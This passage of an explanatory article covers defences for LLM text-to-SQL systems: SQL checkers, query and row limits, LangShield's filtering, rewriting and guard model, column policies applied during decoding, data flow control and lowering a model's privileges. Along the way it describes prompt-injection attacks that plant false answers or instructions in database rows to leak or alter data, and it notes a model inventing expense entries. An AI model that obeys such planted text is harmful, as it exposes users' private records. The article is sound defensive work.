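A keyword filter might block the query because it contains "drop", the SQL command for deleting a table. A parser finds a single `SELECT` with one table, two columns, one function and two values, all of which the list permits. If the query instead called a function that makes the server wait, the check would reject it because the function isn't on the list. A read-only account might allow that function, since waiting changes no data.

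HeimdaLLM rates this method highly, and has an interest in doing so because it makes such a tool, but the guide also describes the method's weakness. SQL is a large language and every database has its own version, so a determined attacker may find a construct that the checker handles wrongly. The danger is greatest when the checker and the database parse the same text differently. An application can reduce this risk by generating a new query from the checked tree instead of passing on the model's text.

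The guide advises against methods that can't solve the whole problem alone, such as read-only accounts and row-level security. This is too strict, because a company can combine them. A read-only account prevents deletions even if the checker has a bug, and a row-level rule still protects anna if someone forgets to restrict a table in the checker.

### Limits on statements, rows and time

Some harmful queries use only permitted tables and columns, so an application also needs to limit how much a query can do. Allowing only one statement at a time stops an attacker from adding a deletion after an ordinary question. Allowing only one query per question stops planted text from triggering a second query, as in Na2SQL, one of the applications attacked in the Lisbon study.

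A time limit protects against queries like the one that stalled LAMBDA by pairing up the rows of two huge tables. A limit on returned rows wouldn't be enough, because the database might have to form all the pairs to return a single count. In PostgreSQL, a session can change its own time limit, so the check on the SQL also has to reject anything that alters settings.

Row limits mainly slow down theft. With a limit of 100 rows per query, copying a table of 50,000 customers takes at least 500 queries. A user limited to 50 queries a day would need at least ten days, which gives the company time to notice. Because a query can pack many values into a single row, the application should also limit the total size of the result.

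These limits can block or distort legitimate work. A year-end report may run longer than the time limit, and a summary of a shortened result can mislead. Rao and colleagues' assistant, for example, returns the full result but bases its written summary on only the first ten rows. When an application cuts off a result, it should tell the user.

### What LangShield stops

LangShield is a set of LangChain extensions that Pedro and colleagues built to defend against their own attacks. It combines four techniques: query filtering, query rewriting, preloaded data and a second model that inspects results.

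Query filtering parses the generated SQL and lets through only `SELECT` statements. Query rewriting then limits which rows a `SELECT` can reach. Suppose that the `users` table contains these two people and that wiley, who is user 5, asks for everyone's email address:

| user_id | email |
|---|---|
| 2 | anna@example.com |
| 5 | wiley@example.com |

The model writes `SELECT email FROM users`. LangShield finds the table in the syntax tree and replaces it with a nested query:

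```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

The inner query produces a table with only wiley's row, and the outer query reads the email address from that. If wiley claims to be user 2, the model may add the condition `user_id = 2` to the outer query. The database then looks for user 2 in a table that contains only user 5. With σ standing for the selection of rows that meet a condition, the result is empty:

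$$\sigma_{\text{id}=2}\big(\sigma_{\text{id}=5}(\text{users})\big) = \varnothing$$

This has the same effect as row-level security and works with databases that lack it. However, LangShield restricts only the tables the developer listed as sensitive. If someone adds a table of payments and forgets to list it, any user can read all of it. Rejecting queries on unlisted tables would prevent this.

Preloading puts the current user's data into the prompt before the first question, so the model can answer without querying the database. This suits small amounts of data, since longer prompts cost more and take longer to process. But the model still determines whether the preloaded data is enough, and it can write a query if not. Preloading therefore reliably protects other users' records only if the database account has no permission to read them.

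Pedro and colleagues found that the four techniques stopped these attacks:

| Attack | Filtering | Rewriting | Preloading | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Yes | | | |
| Change a record | Yes | | | |
| Read a whole table | | Yes | Yes | |
| Change data despite a rule | Yes | | | |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | | Yes | Yes | |
| Plant a false answer | | | | Yes |
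| Plant an instruction that triggers further queries | Yes | | | Yes |

Filtering stopped all four attacks that change data but none of the other three, and a read-only account should do the same. Only the second model stopped the false answer, and it is the only technique that has to recognise malicious text. Together, the four techniques stopped all seven attacks.

Filtering took an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query and rewriting 1.87 milliseconds, which no user would notice. The second model was much slower, and its accuracy depended on its set-up. When GPT-3.5 was given only the query results, it detected 55% of 60 indirect attacks. It detected 88% when it was also given the user's question, and all 60 when it also had to write a short thought before deciding. GPT-4 detected 98%, 95% and 93% respectively with the same three set-ups.

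In a larger test, the final version detected 99.55% of 1,120 attacks, so it missed about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 had written. Many of the attacks were machine-made rewordings of one another, and the originals weren't written to fool this guard. An attacker who can test prompts against it would probably get more through.

To save time, the final version first runs a small classifier and calls the larger model only if the classifier finds nothing. This cut the total time for the 60 attacks from 147.30 to 64.15 seconds. Pedro and colleagues give the average as 0.43 seconds per sample, which would fit 150 samples, but 64.15 seconds divided by 60 is about 1.07. Ordinary users don't save any time, because harmless results normally go through both models. If the total without the classifier covers 60 prompts, they would wait about 2.5 seconds longer for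 each result.

LangShield doesn't include database permissions, because developers have to set these in the database, not in LangChain. Pedro and colleagues recommend using them alongside LangShield. In their later article for practitioners, they conclude that developers still need controls outside the model, even if further training makes it less likely to obey malicious prompts.

### Rules about how data may be used

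Some data is sensitive in one part of a query and harmless in another. A company may want to hide individual salaries but publish the average. Blocking the salary column would also block the average, but allowing it would let anyone list the salaries.

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, enforce such distinctions while the model is writing. A policy may allow a column anywhere, only in conditions, only inside an aggregate such as an average, or nowhere. When the model is about to write a column name, a program works out from the unfinished query which of these uses comes next. It then sets the score *z* of every forbidden column to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero:

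$$\Pr[c] = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad z_c = -\infty \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr[c] = 0$$

The model can therefore write `AVG(salary)` but not `SELECT salary`. If no column is permitted at that point, the system refuses the request.

In tests with three open models, none of the queries produced with the method broke the policy. Models given the policy only in the prompt broke it in 1.7% to 40.9% of cases on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the method returned a permitted, working query for up to 88.7% of questions, though not always the right one. Even the largest model got the correct result for only 48.2% of the permitted questions on that benchmark. The two smaller models did 5 to 18 percentage points worse than with prompting alone. The method also requires direct access to the model's scores, so a company that uses a commercial model through its developer's service generally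 can't apply it.

A permitted average can still reveal one person's salary. If a query asks for the average salary of people named Anna and there is only one Anna, the result is her salary. The company also needs to set a minimum number of people whose records go into each result.

Data flow control provides such rules. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, start from provenance, the record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. A rule names a table, sets a condition on the contributing rows, and specifies what happens when a result fails the condition. For example, a company could require every published average to cover at least three employees. The system enforces the rule by adding a condition to the query:

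```sql
SELECT department, AVG(salary)
FROM employees
GROUP BY department
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT employee_id) >= 3;
```

A department with two employees disappears from the result, and so would an average for Anna alone.

Summers and Wu write provenance as algebra, using multiplication for rows that a query joins and addition for rows that it combines in a total. If a customer's row *t* joins two orders, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the provenance of their total is:

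$$t \cdot s_1 + t \cdot s_2 = t \cdot (s_1 + s_2)$$

The two sides describe the same total, but the left has four symbols and the right has three. The database may compute the total either way, so a rule that counted symbols could give different decisions for the same question. The system avoids this by always applying its rules to the expanded form on the left.

Rules can also govern changes to data. Summers and Wu's main example is an assistant that reads a user's receipts and enters business expenses for a tax return. It needs permission to do both, so access rights can't stop it from entering the full price of a restaurant meal when only half is deductible. A data flow rule can reject that entry. Another rule can require every expense to come from an existing receipt, so the assistant can't enter one that the model made up.

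In an earlier version of the idea, Summers and colleagues propose guarding against planted instructions by marking each row as sanitised or unsanitised and removing any result that draws on unsanitised rows before it reaches the model. Rows written by users or agents start as unsanitised. This would stop the false answer on the job site, but the site would have to check every new posting before the chatbot could mention it. If a classifier did the checking, its mistakes would let planted text through.

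The evaluation of data flow control mostly concerns speed. Recording full provenance can slow a query down by thousands of times, so the system calculates only what each rule needs. Summers and Wu tested one simple rule on five database systems using TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, and found an average slowdown close to zero. In a detailed test on one system, only one query slowed down by 10% or more.

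They also compared data flow control with GPT-5.2 on 1,000 updates to a table, about 30% of which made forbidden changes. Both made the right decision every time, but data flow control was about 100 times faster. Nobody tried to mislead GPT-5.2 in this test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle an attack.

The system doesn't yet support some constructs, including recursion and certain forms of negation. It also checks one query at a time, so it misses leaks through combined queries.

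### Matching the model's rights to the text it reads

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a principle that came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If wiley types a request, the model should be able to do only what wiley could do himself, so disguising the request would not give him any extra access.

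The principle also applies to text that the model finds in the database. If an employee asks a question and the results include a stranger's text, the model has now read words from both. Its rights *R* should shrink to those that the two people share:

$$R_{\text{model}} = R_{\text{employee}} \cap R_{\text{stranger}}$$

The system that Naik and colleagues attacked met only half of this requirement, because its agent kept the user's full rights after reading an outsider's text. If the system had reduced those rights at that point, the agent could not have fetched the private data.

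This restriction can get in the way of ordinary work. If an employee asked for customer feedback and then for internal sales figures, the model would no longer have access to the figures. The database can't enforce the restriction alone, because it has no record of which texts are in the model's prompt. The application has to track those texts or separate the two tasks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways to separate untrusted text from the choice of actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model decides on all its actions before it reads any stored data, so a planted instruction can't add a new one. In the dual-model pattern, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and the model that can use tools never sees it. For example, the model without tools might count the complaints in the feedback and pass on only the number.

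Neither pattern guarantees a correct answer, because planted text can still make the reading model report the wrong number of complaints. An application that shows the original rows next to the chatbot's answer at least lets the user check it.

### How much flexibility do these defences cost?

Prewritten queries offer the most security against disguised requests, but many companies adopted text-to-SQL systems because they didn't want to write every query in advance. In *AgentNLQ*, Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain that business users want quick answers without having to learn SQL or how the company's tables are related. Their system, built at the bank JPMorganChase, scored 78.1% on the BIRD benchmark. It used older models, so current ones may do better. Still, a query that a person has written and tested can be more reliable as well as safer.

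Many ordinary questions also need queries of the same form. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) collected 20,489 queries for 376 databases and replaced their names and values with blanks. Just 140 of the resulting templates covered half of the queries, and 605 covered 70%, but covering 90% took 2,565. Programmers can therefore prepare templates for common questions fairly easily but would struggle to cover the rest.

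These numbers are only a rough guide for a single company. Most of the questions came from benchmarks, not from people at work. A template also doesn't specify the tables and columns, so one template may correspond to many prewritten queries. But a single company has far fewer databases to cover.

*Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes the SQL but must follow a known template. A template with fixed wording can make the model fill in the blanks less accurately, while a more flexible one takes longer to run. The approach also needs a check on the names and values, because a query with a harmless structure can still access someone else's rows.

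The choice is easier to see in one case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an analytics assistant that writes SQL to fetch a company's data and Python code to analyse it. Suppose that a manager asks it to show the distribution of salaries in department C:

| Design | What the manager gets | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the database | An answer, with any follow-up questions | Leaks, deletions and false answers |
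| Prewritten queries | An answer only if a programmer prepared this report | The model picks the wrong report |
| Free SQL with the manager's own rights | An answer if the manager may see these salaries | False answers from planted text, and leaks through combined queries |
| Free SQL, with results hidden from the model | A chart drawn by code, but no automatic follow-up | Harmful SQL or code in response to the manager's own request |
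| Human approval of every step | An answer after several interruptions | A tired reviewer approves a harmful step |

If the results are hidden from the model, it can't judge whether they answer the question or decide to run another query, though the manager can still ask for another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval of every step impractical, because the number of approvals grows with every question and every query the agent sends. They also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the code needs.

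For employees who analyse data, free SQL with their own database rights is often reasonable, because they could run the same queries without the assistant. The company can add time limits and keep outsiders' text away from the model. A public chatbot needs free SQL less, since most customers ask about their own orders, bills or deliveries. Prewritten queries also suit actions that change data, even in an assistant for employees, because actions such as cancelling an order tend to vary less than the reports analysts need.
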